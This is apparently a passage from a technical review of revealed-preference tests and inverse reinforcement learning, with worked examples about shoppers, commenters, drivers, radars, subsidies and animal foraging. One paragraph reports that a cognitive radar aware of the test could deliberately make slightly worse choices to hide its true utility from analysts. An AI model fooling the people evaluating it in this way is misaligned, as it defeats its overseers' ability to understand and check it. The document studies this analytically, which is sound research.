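Prices also have to vary. If only Dan's income changed, he could never afford the basket he bought with more money on the other day, so he couldn't contradict himself. The test needs overlapping budgets, each including baskets the other doesn't. An analyst who watches a demonstrator in one environment has the equivalent of a single budget. Rewiring the buttons in the two-room world made a test possible for the same reason that Tuesday's new prices did.

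IRL analysts can't always assume that a demonstrator prefers more to less. That assumption is reasonable for a shopper buying food, but there is no general rule that a demonstrator prefers one room in a maze to another.

### How badly a shopper fails, and how easily a random one passes

One mistake is enough to violate GARP, so economists also measure the size of the violation with Afriat's efficiency index. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) defines the underlying relaxation, in which a purchase reveals a preference over another basket only if that basket would have cost at most a fraction e of what the shopper spent. The index is the highest e below which all contradictions disappear. Dan's index is 9/12, or 0.75. Whichever basket he prefers, on one of the two days he spent 12 on the other basket when his favourite cost 9, wasting a quarter of that day's budget.

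The index can miss a violation. Suppose Dan had bought 4 apples and 4 loaves on Monday, and 5 apples and 2 loaves on Tuesday as before. Monday's basket would have cost exactly 12 on Tuesday, so his choices still violate GARP. But the slightest reduction in e removes that comparison, so his index is 1, the same as Carla's. *Revealed Rationality* warns about such ties.

Carla's perfect score is also weak evidence that she chose optimally, because most random shoppers would pass the same test. In 1987 Bronars proposed measuring the power of these tests by how often random choices fail them. A shopper who picks a random point on each day's budget line, with fractions of a loaf allowed, violates GARP only by buying fewer than 4 of a possible 12 apples on Monday and fewer than 4 of a possible 12 loaves on Tuesday. Each has a one in three chance, so both happen one time in nine, and 89% of random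 shoppers pass. If they shopped ten times at each set of prices, only about 3% would pass.

More overlap between budgets makes failures more common but less serious. With prices of 1 and 1.1 instead of 1 and 2, about 23% of random shoppers fail the two-day test, but none can have an index below 0.91. If an analyst reports a high average index without simulating random choices for the same budgets, the result may reflect only the budgets. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency* (2025) compares consistency measures on data from laboratory experiments and scanner data from shops.

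### Demonstrators who pay for information

Carla and Dan knew what they were buying, but many demonstrators have to find out first, which takes effort. Under rational inattention, a demonstrator may make an error because avoiding it wasn't worth the effort. Caplin and Dean (2015) showed that this can't explain every error.

Suppose a player wins a prize for correctly saying whether a faint light is red or blue, and the two colours are equally likely. The prize is 1 in one task and 10 in another. Looking harder improves the player's accuracy but takes effort, and the analyst can't observe the effort or how much the player minds it.

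A rational player must use whatever they have noticed. A player who is right only 40% of the time would do better by reversing every answer, so laziness cannot explain their behaviour. In general, across the cases where a rational player gives a particular answer, no other answer would do better on average.

The other condition compares tasks. Let G(i, j) be the expected winnings in task j with the attention the player pays in task i, and let C₁ and C₂ be the unknown costs of that attention. If the player chose the best level of attention in each task, then

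G(1, 1) − C₁ ≥ G(2, 1) − C₂

G(2, 2) − C₂ ≥ G(1, 2) − C₁

Adding these removes the costs:

G(1, 1) + G(2, 2) ≥ G(2, 1) + G(1, 2)

So swapping the player's attention between tasks must not raise total winnings. Caplin and Dean call this condition, extended to any number of tasks, No Improving Attention Cycles. A player who is right 90% of the time for a prize of 1 and 60% of the time for a prize of 10 wins 0.9 + 6 = 6.9 on average. Swapping the two accuracies would give 0.6 + 9 = 9.6. The player is giving more attention to the task with the smaller prize, and no cost of attention can explain that.

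Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021) prove that this condition is a special case of Afriat's inequalities in which every λ is the same. But if the λ's may differ, the player passes as long as a unit of money counts at least ten times as much in the low-stakes task. Caplin and Dean's test is strict because it takes the utilities as given and fixes the exchange rate between winnings and attention. An IRL analyst who must also infer the utilities can always suppose that the player cares more about the smaller prize.

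### YouTube comments

*Rationally Inattentive Inverse Reinforcement Learning Explains YouTube Commenting Behavior* (Hoiles, Krishnamurthy and Pattanayak, 2019) applied these conditions to 140,000 videos from 2007 to 2015, with over 9 million users. It treated the audience of each of 18 video categories as a single agent. The state was whether a video had more than 10,000 views after one day. The action was one of six combinations of comment level (at least 100 comments after two days, or fewer) and whether likes were well ahead of dislikes, well behind or close. Each category had its own unknown utility, and the cost of attention was also unknown.

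Hoiles and colleagues tested the categories in pairs, and 45 of the 153 pairs passed. These were all the possible pairs among ten of the categories, which contain 90% of the videos. They conclude that most groups are rationally inattentive, and that the rest nearly are. The failing pairs failed by an average of 0.12%, relative to the size of the inferred utilities. But the passing pairs passed by only 0.7%, and the results include no pass rate for random behaviour, so it is hard to say whether either number is small.

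The outcome depended heavily on the assumed cost. Only two of the 18 categories passed when attention had to follow a standard formula from information theory, but all 18 passed when Hoiles and colleagues dropped the condition on attention. The published conditions hold, with equality, if every utility is constant. Some pairs failed, so the calculation presumably had a further requirement that excluded constant utilities.

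Hoiles and colleagues also infer that users prefer to comment on popular videos. Popular videos do get more comments in total because they have more viewers, but their average viewer is less likely to comment. In the fitted curve, the number of comments is 0.023 × views^0.88, which is about ten comments per 1,000 views for a video with 1,000 views and six per 1,000 for a video with 100,000.

The study's headline result is that the inferred utilities predict commenting behaviour with 83% accuracy. That figure comes from 18 predictions on held-back data, one for each view level in each of nine categories. The utilities correctly predicted whether the number of comments would be high or low in 15 cases, but predicted the exact action in only five. Guessing many comments for videos with many views and few for the others would have got 16 of the 18 right. The study shows that real data can fail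 a rational inattention test, but it is weak evidence that the utilities describe what commenters want.

### Radars that may be optimising

*Identifying Cognitive Radars* (Krishnamurthy, Angley and colleagues, 2020) applies Afriat's theorem to radars. A team flying drones wants to know whether an enemy radar is optimising something, because the team could then predict the radar's behaviour and perhaps jam it. In one version, the radar divides its time among several drones. The analyst treats time as the good, and the price of time on each drone depends on how precisely the radar can already predict that drone's position. The drones change these prices by manoeuvring.

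A shopper has a real budget, but the radar's budget is the analyst's assumption that its average tracking precision is capped. A radar that fails the test may have been optimising under some other limit. Krishnamurthy and colleagues point out that the failure may also be due to measurement error, so they design a statistical test for noisy data. They also choose the manoeuvres to minimise the chance of passing a radar that isn't optimising, while limiting the chance of failing one that is. Bronars had the same concern about power, but here the experimenter can set the prices through the choice of manoeuvres.

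Krishnamurthy describes how a radar that knows about the test could interfere with it by making slightly worse choices, so that its true utility only just satisfies Afriat's inequalities. An enemy would then have trouble recognising that utility. Analysts usually assume that a demonstrator isn't trying to mislead them, which is hard to justify for military equipment.

The same monograph covers demonstrators who decide when to stop gathering evidence, such as a detector that can either take another measurement or announce a result. The analyst tries to reconstruct the penalties for continuing and for stopping. The argument about swapping attention also applies here. If a detector waits longer when the penalty for errors is low than when it is high, swapping its stopping rules between the two situations would lower the total penalty for errors without any extra waiting, so the detector can't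 be optimal in both.

With several demonstrators, any set of choices might again pass the test. Krishnamurthy notes that the conditions for equilibrium play in a general game may always be satisfiable. These conditions can fail in a potential game, where a single function captures every player's incentive to change strategy.

### Language models as shoppers

Researchers have recently begun to run these tests on language models by describing a budget in the prompt and treating the model's answer as the chosen basket. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* finds that the results vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject of the choice. It recommends using the tests to diagnose a trained system, not as evidence that it has a stable utility.

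It can be hard to decide whose choices a test is measuring. Suppose a model answers as Dan's neighbour on Monday and as Dan's aunt on Tuesday. Each character can have consistent tastes, yet their combined choices can violate GARP, as Dan's do. *Revealed Rationality* therefore suggests fixing a role and testing for consistency within it. A model that passes within every role but fails across roles may have many utility functions, or it may have none of its own.

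*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) uses the probabilities that a model gives to each possible next token. An analyst can convert any probabilities into utilities, so the conversion alone is not evidence of preferences. The paper therefore adds conditions that a model could fail. For example, two labels for the same option should be equally likely. A model that usually picks whichever option comes first fails this condition, and an analyst who didn't check for this could mistake the effect of the order for a preference.

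Some researchers want to use consistency to improve models as well as test them. *Revealed Rationality* proposes using the conditions for regularisation, by penalising inconsistency during training, and *GARP-EFM* (2026) aims to improve models with revealed preference structure. If developers train a model to satisfy GARP, passing a GARP test mainly shows that the training worked.

### What an analyst learns from a pass

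If choices pass the test, many utilities fit them. With both λ's at 1, for example, Carla's Tuesday basket can be worth anything from 6 less to 6 more than her Monday basket, so the analyst can't tell which one she prefers.

Carla's earlier choices can still be used to predict a later one. Suppose that on Wednesday apples and loaves both cost 1 and she has 10 to spend. Either of her earlier baskets would cost exactly 10. If she buys 9 apples and 1 loaf instead, she violates GARP, because that basket would have cost only 11 on Monday, when she spent 12 on a basket she could also buy now. Checking the other possibilities in the same way shows that she must buy between 2 and 8 apples to satisfy GARP. Every utility that fits her earlier choices predicts a purchase in that range, but different utilities predict different numbers of apples.

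A shopper can also pass the test without comparing any baskets. Suppose a program always spends half its money on apples and half on bread. This maximises the number of apples multiplied by the number of loaves at every set of prices, so the program will pass however many budgets the analyst tries. Its choices cannot settle whether we should say that it wants that product to be large.

### Optimality as a working assumption

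One could object that optimality is really an assumption in this work, not a hypothesis. Even Krishnamurthy and colleagues, who do test for optimality, call it their "working assumption" about the kind of radar they are looking for. If researchers respond to every failure by changing the reward or the constraints, they never test optimality at all.

Evolutionary biologists had this argument in the 1970s. They often explain a trait by showing that it is the best solution to some problem the animal faces. In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, Gould and Lewontin (1979) complained that when one such explanation failed, their colleagues looked for another of the same kind and rarely considered that the trait might be a by-product of something else, like spandrels, the triangular spaces that appear wherever a dome rests on arches.

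Maynard Smith had given the standard reply a year earlier, in *Optimization Theory in Evolution* (1978), and he and Parker restated it in *Optimality Theory in Evolutionary Biology* (1990). Biologists who build these models assume that nature optimises, rather than testing whether it does, so that they can test particular claims about what an animal is maximising and what limits it.

Suppose a bird collects insects for its chicks. The first takes one minute to find, the second takes two more minutes, the third four more and the fourth eight more. If the bird maximises insects per minute, it should bring back two when the round trip to the nest takes two minutes, and three when the trip takes ten. A bird that brings two from both distances contradicts the model. A biologist might then suggest that its beak holds only two. Gould and Lewontin criticised this kind of after-the-fact explanation,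 but this one can be tested by measuring the beak.

This is a good defence of a research method, but it also means that a successful model supports the claim about insects per minute much more than the claim that birds optimise.

Afriat's test comes closer to testing optimality itself, because it covers every increasing utility function at once. If Dan fails the test, unusual tastes can't explain the failure, as long as his tastes stay the same and he prefers having more. His choices could still be optimal if he was shopping for a guest on Tuesday, or if Monday's apples were bruised. An analyst could check either explanation, as with the beak.

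The biologists' defence is harder to use for people. Natural selection gives biologists an independent reason to expect a bird's foraging to serve its reproduction, so they have a short list of plausible goals before they watch the bird. An IRL analyst studying a person has no comparable theory of what that person should be maximising. When a model fails, the analyst has far more rewards to try next, and most of them cannot be checked against a physical trait such as a beak.

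## Predicting behaviour after a real change

An analyst can also test an inferred reward by using it to predict what the demonstrator will do next. How much a correct prediction proves depends on how much the new situation differs from the old one. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) uses this difference to grade research on how people travel. Trips held back from the original data show how well a model predicts the same population on the same roads. Trips from another place or population test whether it generalises. To find out whether the model has recovered people's preferences, researchers need a deliberate change, such as a new toll, or artificial travellers with known preferences.

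Suppose a city has a bridge and a tunnel. The tunnel takes five minutes longer, and drivers choose the bridge 73% of the time, so the log-odds are about 1. One reward that fits penalises each minute of travel by 0.2, in units of noise. Another penalises taking the tunnel by 1, regardless of travel time. Next month's trips can't show which is right if the routes stay the same, because both rewards predict 73%.

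Data from a second city can distinguish the two rewards if the bridge there is slower than the tunnel. If it takes ten minutes longer, the first reward predicts that 12% of drivers will choose the bridge, while the second still predicts 73%. But the second city has different drivers, so if 40% of them choose the bridge, both rewards may be wrong, or these drivers may mind delays less than those in the first city.

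The strictest test is to change something for the same drivers, such as by charging a toll on the bridge on randomly chosen days. Toll days and other days then differ only in the toll, apart from chance. Neither reward can predict the response yet, because neither includes how much drivers value money. The analyst has to add an estimate of that value before the toll starts, perhaps from what drivers pay to park closer to work. The drivers' response to the toll can then show that the estimate was wrong.

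### Held-out trips in Pittsburgh and on Google Maps

Observationally equivalent rewards always get the same score on held-out data from the same environment. In the two-room world, the average log-probability of a held-out choice is about −0.66 under all four rewards in the table. A program that copies the demonstrator by counting its choices will get the same score once it has seen enough of them.

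The best-known test on real people is of this kind. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) recorded the routes of 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh for 12 weeks. They fitted a single soft-optimal model to all the drivers, with a reward built from 22 features of a route, such as the miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. They used a fifth of the usable trips to fit the model and the other 7,403 to test it.

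Given the start and destination of a trip, the model predicted a most likely route that shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one on average. Rawat and Rust describe this figure as nearly 80% of paths, although it is an average share of distance. The model matched at least 90% of the distance on 53% of trips. A rule that always picks the fastest route, based on the speed of each road, scored 72.4% and 43.1% on the same two measures. The inferred reward therefore improved on this rule by about six percentage points on the first measure and ten on the second.

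The test was a little harder than predicting repeated trips because the reward had to work for new destinations, but the drivers and road network stayed the same.

Held-out trips can still provide evidence against a behavioural model if the reward has few free parameters. Ziebart and colleagues fitted a soft-optimal model and a Boltzmann-rational model with the same features, and the soft-optimal model gave a typical held-out trip nearly three times the probability that the Boltzmann-rational model did.

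This advantage almost disappeared in a much larger study. Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, divided two weeks of trips by date, fitted rewards to one half and tested them on the other. They counted a predicted route as correct only if it matched the real one exactly. In nine metropolitan areas, the best Boltzmann-rational model correctly predicted 49.9% of driving routes, the best soft-optimal model 50.1%, and a hybrid of the two 50.3%.

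For driving worldwide, a rule that combined travel time with hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns achieved 42.8% exact matches, and the hybrid achieved 49.6%. This is a relative improvement of 16%, the lower end of the reported range of 16 to 24%. The upper end is for two-wheelers such as mopeds, for which there were no worldwide data.

Much of the improvement came from giving every road segment its own reward parameter. In the nine areas, the hand-tuned rule got 42.7% of driving routes right. A neural network that calculated rewards from road features got 46.3%, and adding the separate parameters raised this to 50.3%. Some of those parameters compensate for mistakes in the map. One road in Nottingham has a gate that never closes, but the map data wrongly marked the road as private, which gave it a large penalty. The model learned a large positive reward for that segment, which cancelled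 the penalty.

The correction improves predictions as long as the mistake stays in the map. If somebody fixed the map without refitting the reward, the bonus would remain, and the model could predict that drivers will take detours to pass the gate.

The trips also came from people using the app's navigation. Many were probably following its directions, so a route may partly reflect what the app recommended. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that their model will learn some rewards that don't reflect what users prefer. Their aim was to recommend better routes, and the number of exact matches is a reasonable measure for that purpose.

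### New places and new bodies

Barnes and colleagues also used rewards fitted in one region to predict routes in others. They could do this only with rewards based on road features, since a parameter for a particular street applies only to that street. The predictions were less accurate outside the home region. They attribute this to local preferences, but local conditions that the features leave out, such as badly timed traffic lights, could also cause it. The experiment therefore shows that these rewards don't carry over fully, but doesn't establish whether preferences or road conditions are responsible.

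In a simulation, researchers can change the environment and keep everything else fixed. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) did this with a simulated four-legged "ant" trained to run forwards. They compared adversarial IRL with GAIL, which copies the demonstrator's policy without recovering a reward.

In the first test, which used the original body, the copy earned a return of 1,359 and adversarial IRL earned 1,239, compared with 1,538 for the demonstrator. This test alone gives no reason to prefer the inferred reward to the copy.

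They then disabled and shrank the ant's two front legs, and trained a new policy in the changed body using the reward inferred by adversarial IRL, which could depend only on the state. The ant learned to turn towards the forward direction and crawl on its hind legs. Its return averaged 130 over five runs, while training on the true reward gave 316. The copied policy scored −59, and the ant failed to move forwards.

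This comparison favours the inferred reward, because the new policy could practise in the changed body while the copy had to use its old movements. A maze experiment by Fu and colleagues is a better control, because the particle practised in the new maze under every inferred reward. They first trained a simulated particle to reach a goal by going round the left of a wall, then moved the wall so that it had to go round the right. After retraining, only a reward from adversarial IRL that depended on state alone consistently led the particle to the goal. Rewards that could also depend on actions encouraged it to take its old path, which the wall now blocked.

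The demonstrator in the ant experiment was a trained policy with fixed movements. If the researchers had put that policy into the damaged body, it would probably have failed much as the copy did. The copy therefore predicts this demonstrator's behaviour better, while the inferred reward predicts what an ant would do after retraining with the same aim. When people face a new toll, habit might predict their routes better in the first week and the inferred reward might do so after a few months, so an analyst should say in advance which period the prediction covers.

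Two later papers give reasons for caution about the ant result. *f-IRL* (2020) repeated the experiment using Fu and colleagues' code for the environment, but could not match the performance they had reported for adversarial IRL. *oIRL* (2020) tried adversarial IRL on an ant that crawls sideways. The method scored an average of 134 after the experimenters shortened one leg, but −12 after they doubled the length of all the legs, so a reward that transfers to one changed body may not transfer to another.

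### A school subsidy in Mexico

The Mexican programme PROGRESA lowered the price of schooling by paying families whose children attended school, and a randomised experiment measured its effects. *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (Wolpin and Todd, 2006) used the experiment to test an economic model of how parents decide about schooling and about having more children.

Wolpin and Todd fitted the model without any data from after the programme began. According to the working-paper version, *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, the data covered the control group, plus the treatment group before the experiment. None of these families had received the subsidy. They then used the model to predict the programme's effects and compared the predictions with the experimental estimates.

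A model can predict the response to a subsidy that no family in its data has received because the data contain another price that varies. Parents who send a child to school give up the wage that the child could earn, and this wage differs from village to village. In the simplest version of the argument, schooling is worth A to the parents, each peso is worth c, the child could earn w, and the subsidy is s. With other family income y, the parents choose school if

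A + c(y + s) ≥ c(y + w)

which simplifies to

A ≥ c(w − s)

Only the difference between the wage and the subsidy matters. A family offered a subsidy of 50 pesos, whose child could earn 200, should behave like a similar family offered no subsidy, whose child could earn 150. An analyst can observe families of the second kind before the programme exists.

Wolpin and Todd report that the predicted effects tracked the experimental ones. The model could easily have failed this test, since one that only copied the behaviour of unsubsidised families would have predicted no effect. Because the treatment group was chosen at random, other differences between the families, such as richer parents valuing school more, are unlikely to explain the agreement.

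The success supports the whole set of assumptions, including the assumption that a peso of subsidy counts for as much as a peso of the child's wages. That assumption could have been false, because a family with a child at school has to buy books and shoes and so may have more use for an extra peso. An analyst who doubts it can drop it and estimate the effect of the subsidy directly from the treated families. But those families then can't be used to test the model, because their responses were used to fit it.

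It is harder to say how much the prediction's success depends on assuming that parents maximise a reward. An analyst could record how attendance varies with children's wages, then predict a family's attendance under the subsidy from that of families whose children's wages are lower by the same amount. This method also predicts the programme's effect and makes the same assumption about pesos, but it doesn't specify what parents maximise. Rawat and Rust accept that purely statistical models can predict the effects of some policy changes when past policies have varied enough. In Mexico, variation in wages could substitute for variation in policy.

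The comparison would be stronger evidence for the reward if the model succeeded where the statistical rule failed. For example, the model might better predict the timing of decisions if parents keep a child in school this year partly because the subsidy will be larger next year.

Wolpin and Todd also used the model to forecast effects beyond the life of the experiment and to assess untried subsidies. The agreement between predicted and measured effects is a good reason to take those forecasts seriously, particularly for subsidies similar to the one in the experiment. It is weaker evidence about a policy that works in another way, such as building schools closer to the villages, because the effect of that policy depends on how parents value travel time.

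### Paywalls in serial fiction

Rawat and Rust describe a recent business study that uses adversarial IRL to make predictions about prices. In it, Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026) use readers' decisions to continue or stop reading serial fiction to infer what those readers want. At each episode, the reader compares the cost of access with the expected value of reading further. The reward depends on the text of the chapters, which a neural network processes, and can differ between groups of readers. Lee and colleagues anchor the reward by assuming that leaving the story is worth zero and that readers who leave don't come back.

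They then use the inferred reward to simulate other pricing policies. In these simulations, free access helps readers who are willing to pay a lot get through the weaker episodes and can lead them to buy more later. Charging for the most engaging episodes and leaving the weaker ones free raises revenue.

These results are forecasts, which a publisher could test by randomly assigning readers to different paywalls and comparing how far they read and how much they pay. Until then, support for the forecasts depends on how well the model fits past behaviour and how plausible its assumptions are.

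Some forecasts depend on the anchor more than others. The anchor may be wrong, because leaving might be worth more on evenings when the reader has something better to do. That error matters little when the publisher adds a charge to an existing option, as with any known payment. It matters more when readers get a new option, such as waiting a day to read an episode free. The value of waiting depends on the value of the reader's situation tomorrow, and a wrong anchor distorts the estimate of that value.

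Past data may also contain little information about how much readers mind paying. If the publisher has always charged for its best episodes, the effects of price and quality will be hard to separate.

Transport researchers have the same shortage of tests. Tran and colleagues find that the evidence is strongest for tasks such as planning on large networks and inferring routes from incomplete records, and limited for actual interventions. They warn that a reward that reproduces present behaviour may not give credible predictions about a toll or a road closure. Tolls are also difficult because drivers affect one another. If a toll moves many drivers from a bridge to a tunnel, the tunnel gets slower and some drivers go back. A traffic prediction could therefore be wrong because the congestion model is wrong, even if the reward is right.

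### After a correct prediction

Suppose the city with the bridge and the tunnel introduces its toll on the bridge, and the drivers respond exactly as the analyst predicted. The analyst had assumed that they know the tunnel takes five minutes longer and that each minute of travel lowers their reward by 0.2. The prediction would be the same if each minute lowered their reward by only 0.1 but they believed the tunnel took ten minutes longer. Under both explanations, the log-odds of choosing the bridge are 1 before the toll. If the toll lowers the reward for taking the bridge by 1.5, the log-odds fall to −0.5, and 38% of drivers still choose the bridge. A toll of any other size would also change the log-odds equally under both explanations, so the drivers' response to a toll can't show which one is correct.

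A road sign showing the true travel times can distinguish drivers who already knew those times from drivers who overestimated the delay. With the sign in place and no toll, drivers who already knew the times will go on choosing the bridge 73% of the time, while those who overestimated the delay will choose it 62% of the time. The successful toll experiment therefore supports the analyst's predictions about other tolls, but it is little help in predicting the effect of better information.

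Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed planner and reward also predict the same response to every toll as the original pair, so even the sign of that response cannot rule them out.

A more ordinary version of this problem affects the Mexican subsidy. In the inequality above, A is the value that parents put on schooling, which includes what they expect an educated child to earn. Suppose A is low in some village. The parents may know the benefits of school but need the child's help at home, or they may underestimate how much more the child would earn after finishing school. Both explanations give the same A, so they predict the same response to the subsidy.

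The two cases lead to different judgements about whether the subsidy makes the family better off. In the first, the subsidy pays parents to change a decision that was already right for them, while in the second it helps correct a mistake. In both, the model describes the parents' choices, so even a perfect prediction wouldn't show what the children want. Measuring attendance more precisely wouldn't settle any of this, but asking the parents what they think an educated child earns might.

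## Checking inferred goals against self-reports, brain recordings and interventions

Suppose parents in a Mexican village are asked what an educated worker earns, and they name half the true figure. The low value they put on schooling then seems to come at least partly from a mistake about wages. The analyst can conclude this by assuming only that the parents answered the wage question honestly, not that they choose schooling optimally.

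A measurement is independent evidence about an inferred reward if the analyst can relate it to the reward without the behavioural model used in the inference. The interview is independent in this sense, but held-out choices aren't, because the analyst needs that model to predict choices from the reward.

Recent work on animals still relies mostly on checks against behaviour. Jha, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior*, infer rewards that can switch or drift over time from mice catching crickets and mice learning a labyrinth. Their models predicted held-out actions and generated long stretches of realistic behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (2025) compares its model with others on two animal datasets and finds that models need to include the animals' recent history. These are useful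 tests of fit, but if a mouse stops chasing a cricket, a model with switching rewards can describe this as a new objective whether the mouse lost interest in the cricket or lost track of it.

### Passengers in their own driving style

The simplest independent check is to ask people what they want. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, did this with 15 students in a driving simulator. Each student drove a 9.6-mile route and, in a later session, rode as a passenger in four simulated autonomous cars. One replayed the student's own driving, one replayed another student's, one drove aggressively and one drove defensively. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed wobbles in the steering so that the students wouldn't recognise their own driving.

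The students rated each car on four driving tasks for how much they would like it for everyday use and how similar it was to their own driving. The researchers also scored each style's defensiveness from measurements such as the distance to the car in front and the speed in turns.

Nine of the 15 students preferred a style other than their own on at least one task, and the preferred styles were more defensive on average (p = 0.012). On each task, between 80% and 93% preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, but between 46% and 67% failed to identify their own style. The defensiveness of the style they thought was theirs had a correlation of 0.86 with that of the style they preferred and 0.40 with that of their actual style.

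The p-value makes the evidence for a general preference for defensive driving look stronger than it is. The test treated about 60 choices as separate observations, although they came from 15 people, and the difference was significant on only two of the four tasks. On one of the others, the average choice was more aggressive than the students' own driving. The students also did better than chance at recognising their own driving, since guessing among four cars would be wrong 75% of the time.

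Still, the result is a problem for learning from demonstrations, because IRL could infer a reward that perfectly reproduced these students' driving, yet many of them would have preferred a car that drove differently. Basu and colleagues conclude that a car needs other kinds of guidance from its user, because people can demonstrate how they drive but may not be able to demonstrate how they want to be driven. Basu's *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance* attributes the difficulty to the implicit assumption that demonstrations represent optimal driving.

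The ratings don't show that the inferred reward would be wrong for the students as drivers. People may accept a smaller gap when they are driving, and Basu and colleagues cite earlier work in which people preferred lower speeds when they weren't in control. In that case, the reward depends on who is driving. Alternatively, a student may want a three-second gap but be too busy driving to notice that she is keeping a two-second one. An analyst who assumed that she saw the gap correctly would then underestimate how much she cares about distance. Displaying the actual gap on the dashboard could help separate these explanations, because only a student who had misjudged it should slow down.

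Interpreting self-reports also requires a model of how they relate to what people want. The students' reports about how they drive were often wrong. The researchers could tell because they had recorded the driving, but they had no similar record of what the students wanted. The two ratings may also have influenced each other. Someone who likes a car may conclude that it drives as they do, which alone could produce a high correlation.

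Researchers can instead tell people what to aim for. In *Inferring control objectives in a virtual balancing task in humans and monkeys*, human volunteers were told to use one of two control objectives. The researchers simulated both objectives to find features of behaviour that would distinguish them, and used these features to infer which instruction a person had followed. They then applied the method to monkeys, which can't be instructed in this way. The human test depends only on the volunteers doing as they were told, not on the simulated model being right. Extending it to monkeys also assumes that a monkey that moves like an instructed person has the same objective.

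### Inferring beliefs and costs together

Animals can't report their goals or beliefs, and a mistaken belief can look like an unusual preference. *Inverse Rational Control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018) presents a method for inferring both beliefs and preferences from behaviour. The method assumes that the animal acts rationally on its own understanding of the task, which may be wrong.

Their example is an animal that forages at two boxes. Food appears and disappears at random inside each box, and a coloured light gives an unreliable clue about whether any is there. The animal can open a box by pressing a button, walk to the other box, or rest in between.

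In their simulation, food is worth 1 and pressing a button costs 0.3. The simulated animal thinks that food appears in the first box with probability 0.2 per step and disappears with probability 0.1. Suppose, to simplify, that it ignores the light and presses as soon as the chance of food exceeds the cost. One step after emptying the box, it thinks the chance is 0.2. After two steps, it thinks the chance is

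0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34

and presses. The true probabilities are 0.15 and 0.05, which make the chance only 0.27. An analyst who assumed that the animal knew them would infer that pressing costs at most 0.27.

Inverse rational control starts with a guess about the animal's assumptions and costs, and computes what the animal would have believed at each moment. It then adjusts the guess to make the observed actions more likely, and repeats. Wu and colleagues report that this recovered a simulated animal's assumptions and rewards. The method needs a record of everything the animal could see, and treats the animal's sensory noise as negligible.

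Beliefs and costs can be impossible to separate in simpler tasks. *Learning vs. minding* shows this for a linear controller that may have learned only part of how a system behaves. In the earlier unstable system, dx/dt = x + u, a gain of 3 was optimal for only one cost of the permitted form, 3x² + u², assuming the controller had correctly learned how fast the deviation grows. If the controller instead assumes that the deviation grows half as fast, the same gain is optimal for 6x² + u². So someone who has learned the task fully can move exactly like someone who has learned half of it and cares twice as much about the deviation.

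### Looking for the inferred beliefs in neural activity

Measuring the animal's beliefs could break this tie. *Rational thoughts in neural codes* (2020) therefore adds a second step to inverse rational control, in which researchers look for the inferred beliefs in neural activity. The researchers tested this on simulated agents. They trained an artificial neural network on a foraging task, inferred beliefs from its behaviour and then found them in the activity of its units.

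Finding a correlate of an inferred belief is fairly easy. In the foraging task, the chance of food rises with the time since the last press, so any unit that tracks time will correlate with the belief even if nothing in the network represents food. A stricter test checks whether the decoded quantity also changes from moment to moment as the model predicts, including when the light changes. In the Baylor College of Medicine press release *AI helps scientists understand brain activity behind thoughts*, Pitkow says researchers can be confident if the two "run parallel to each other". The simulation shows that the method can work when the agent resembles the model, but it provides no evidence about real brains.

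*Population coding of strategic variables during foraging in freely moving macaques* (Shahidi, Franch and colleagues, 2024) is the closest study with recordings from real animals. Two monkeys moved freely between two boxes 120 cm apart. Food became available in each box after a random delay, averaging between 10 and 30 seconds, and stayed there until the monkey pressed a button. An implant recorded 1,323 units (single neurons or small groups of neurons) in the prefrontal cortex over 30 sessions.

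Shahidi and colleagues used the neural activity before each press to decode how long the monkey had waited and what share of its recent food had come from that box. The true values better predicted whether the press would produce food, but the decoded values better predicted whether the monkey would then switch boxes. We would expect this if the neurons carry the monkey's own estimates, including any errors. Movements of the head, arms and eyes before a press didn't differ significantly between presses followed by staying and those followed by switching.

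The study also shows why such recordings are useful. Foraging animals often divide their choices among food sources roughly in proportion to what each has yielded, a pattern called matching. Shahidi and colleagues simulated one agent that knew the probability of food at both boxes, and another that ignored timing and left after a varying number of failures. Both agents came close to matching, so matching alone can't show which strategy a monkey uses.

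However, Shahidi and colleagues didn't use inverse rational control or infer a reward function. Their recordings support a claim about what the monkeys keep track of, and two monkeys could keep track of the same things even if only one of them minded walking. Lakshminarasimhan, Avila and colleagues (2020), in *Tracking the Mind’s Eye*, likewise studied primates' beliefs, using their eye movements during virtual navigation.

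### What dopamine could add

Dopamine seems to offer a more direct measure of reward. On the standard theory, its release signals a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. *Hidden state inference requires abstract contextual representations in ventral hippocampus* used this theory to compare two explanations of how mice choose between two options. If a mouse learns the value of each option separately, its prediction error for one option should depend only on past outcomes of that option. If it infers which option is currently good, outcomes of the other option should matter too. The dopamine recordings strongly favoured the second explanation. *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning* (Qü, Tai and colleagues, 2025) also links dopamine to this kind of inference.

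Measuring the reward itself is harder. In the usual mathematical version of the theory, the prediction error after action a in state s is

δ = R(s, a) + γV(s′) − V(s)

where V is the value of a state. The last two terms have the same form as potential shaping. If the analyst shapes the reward with a potential Φ, the value of each state falls by Φ, the changes cancel, and δ stays the same.

Suppose an animal in the two-room world has a discount factor of γ = 0.5 and mistakenly leaves room B. Under the original reward, B is worth 2 and the other room is worth 1, so the prediction error is 1 + 0.5 × 1 − 2 = −0.5. Under the reward with a potential of 10 in B, B is worth −8 and the other room is still worth 1, so the error is −9 + 0.5 × 1 − (−8) = −0.5. Even a perfect dopamine recording made while the animal is in the two rooms therefore can't show whether it likes being in B.

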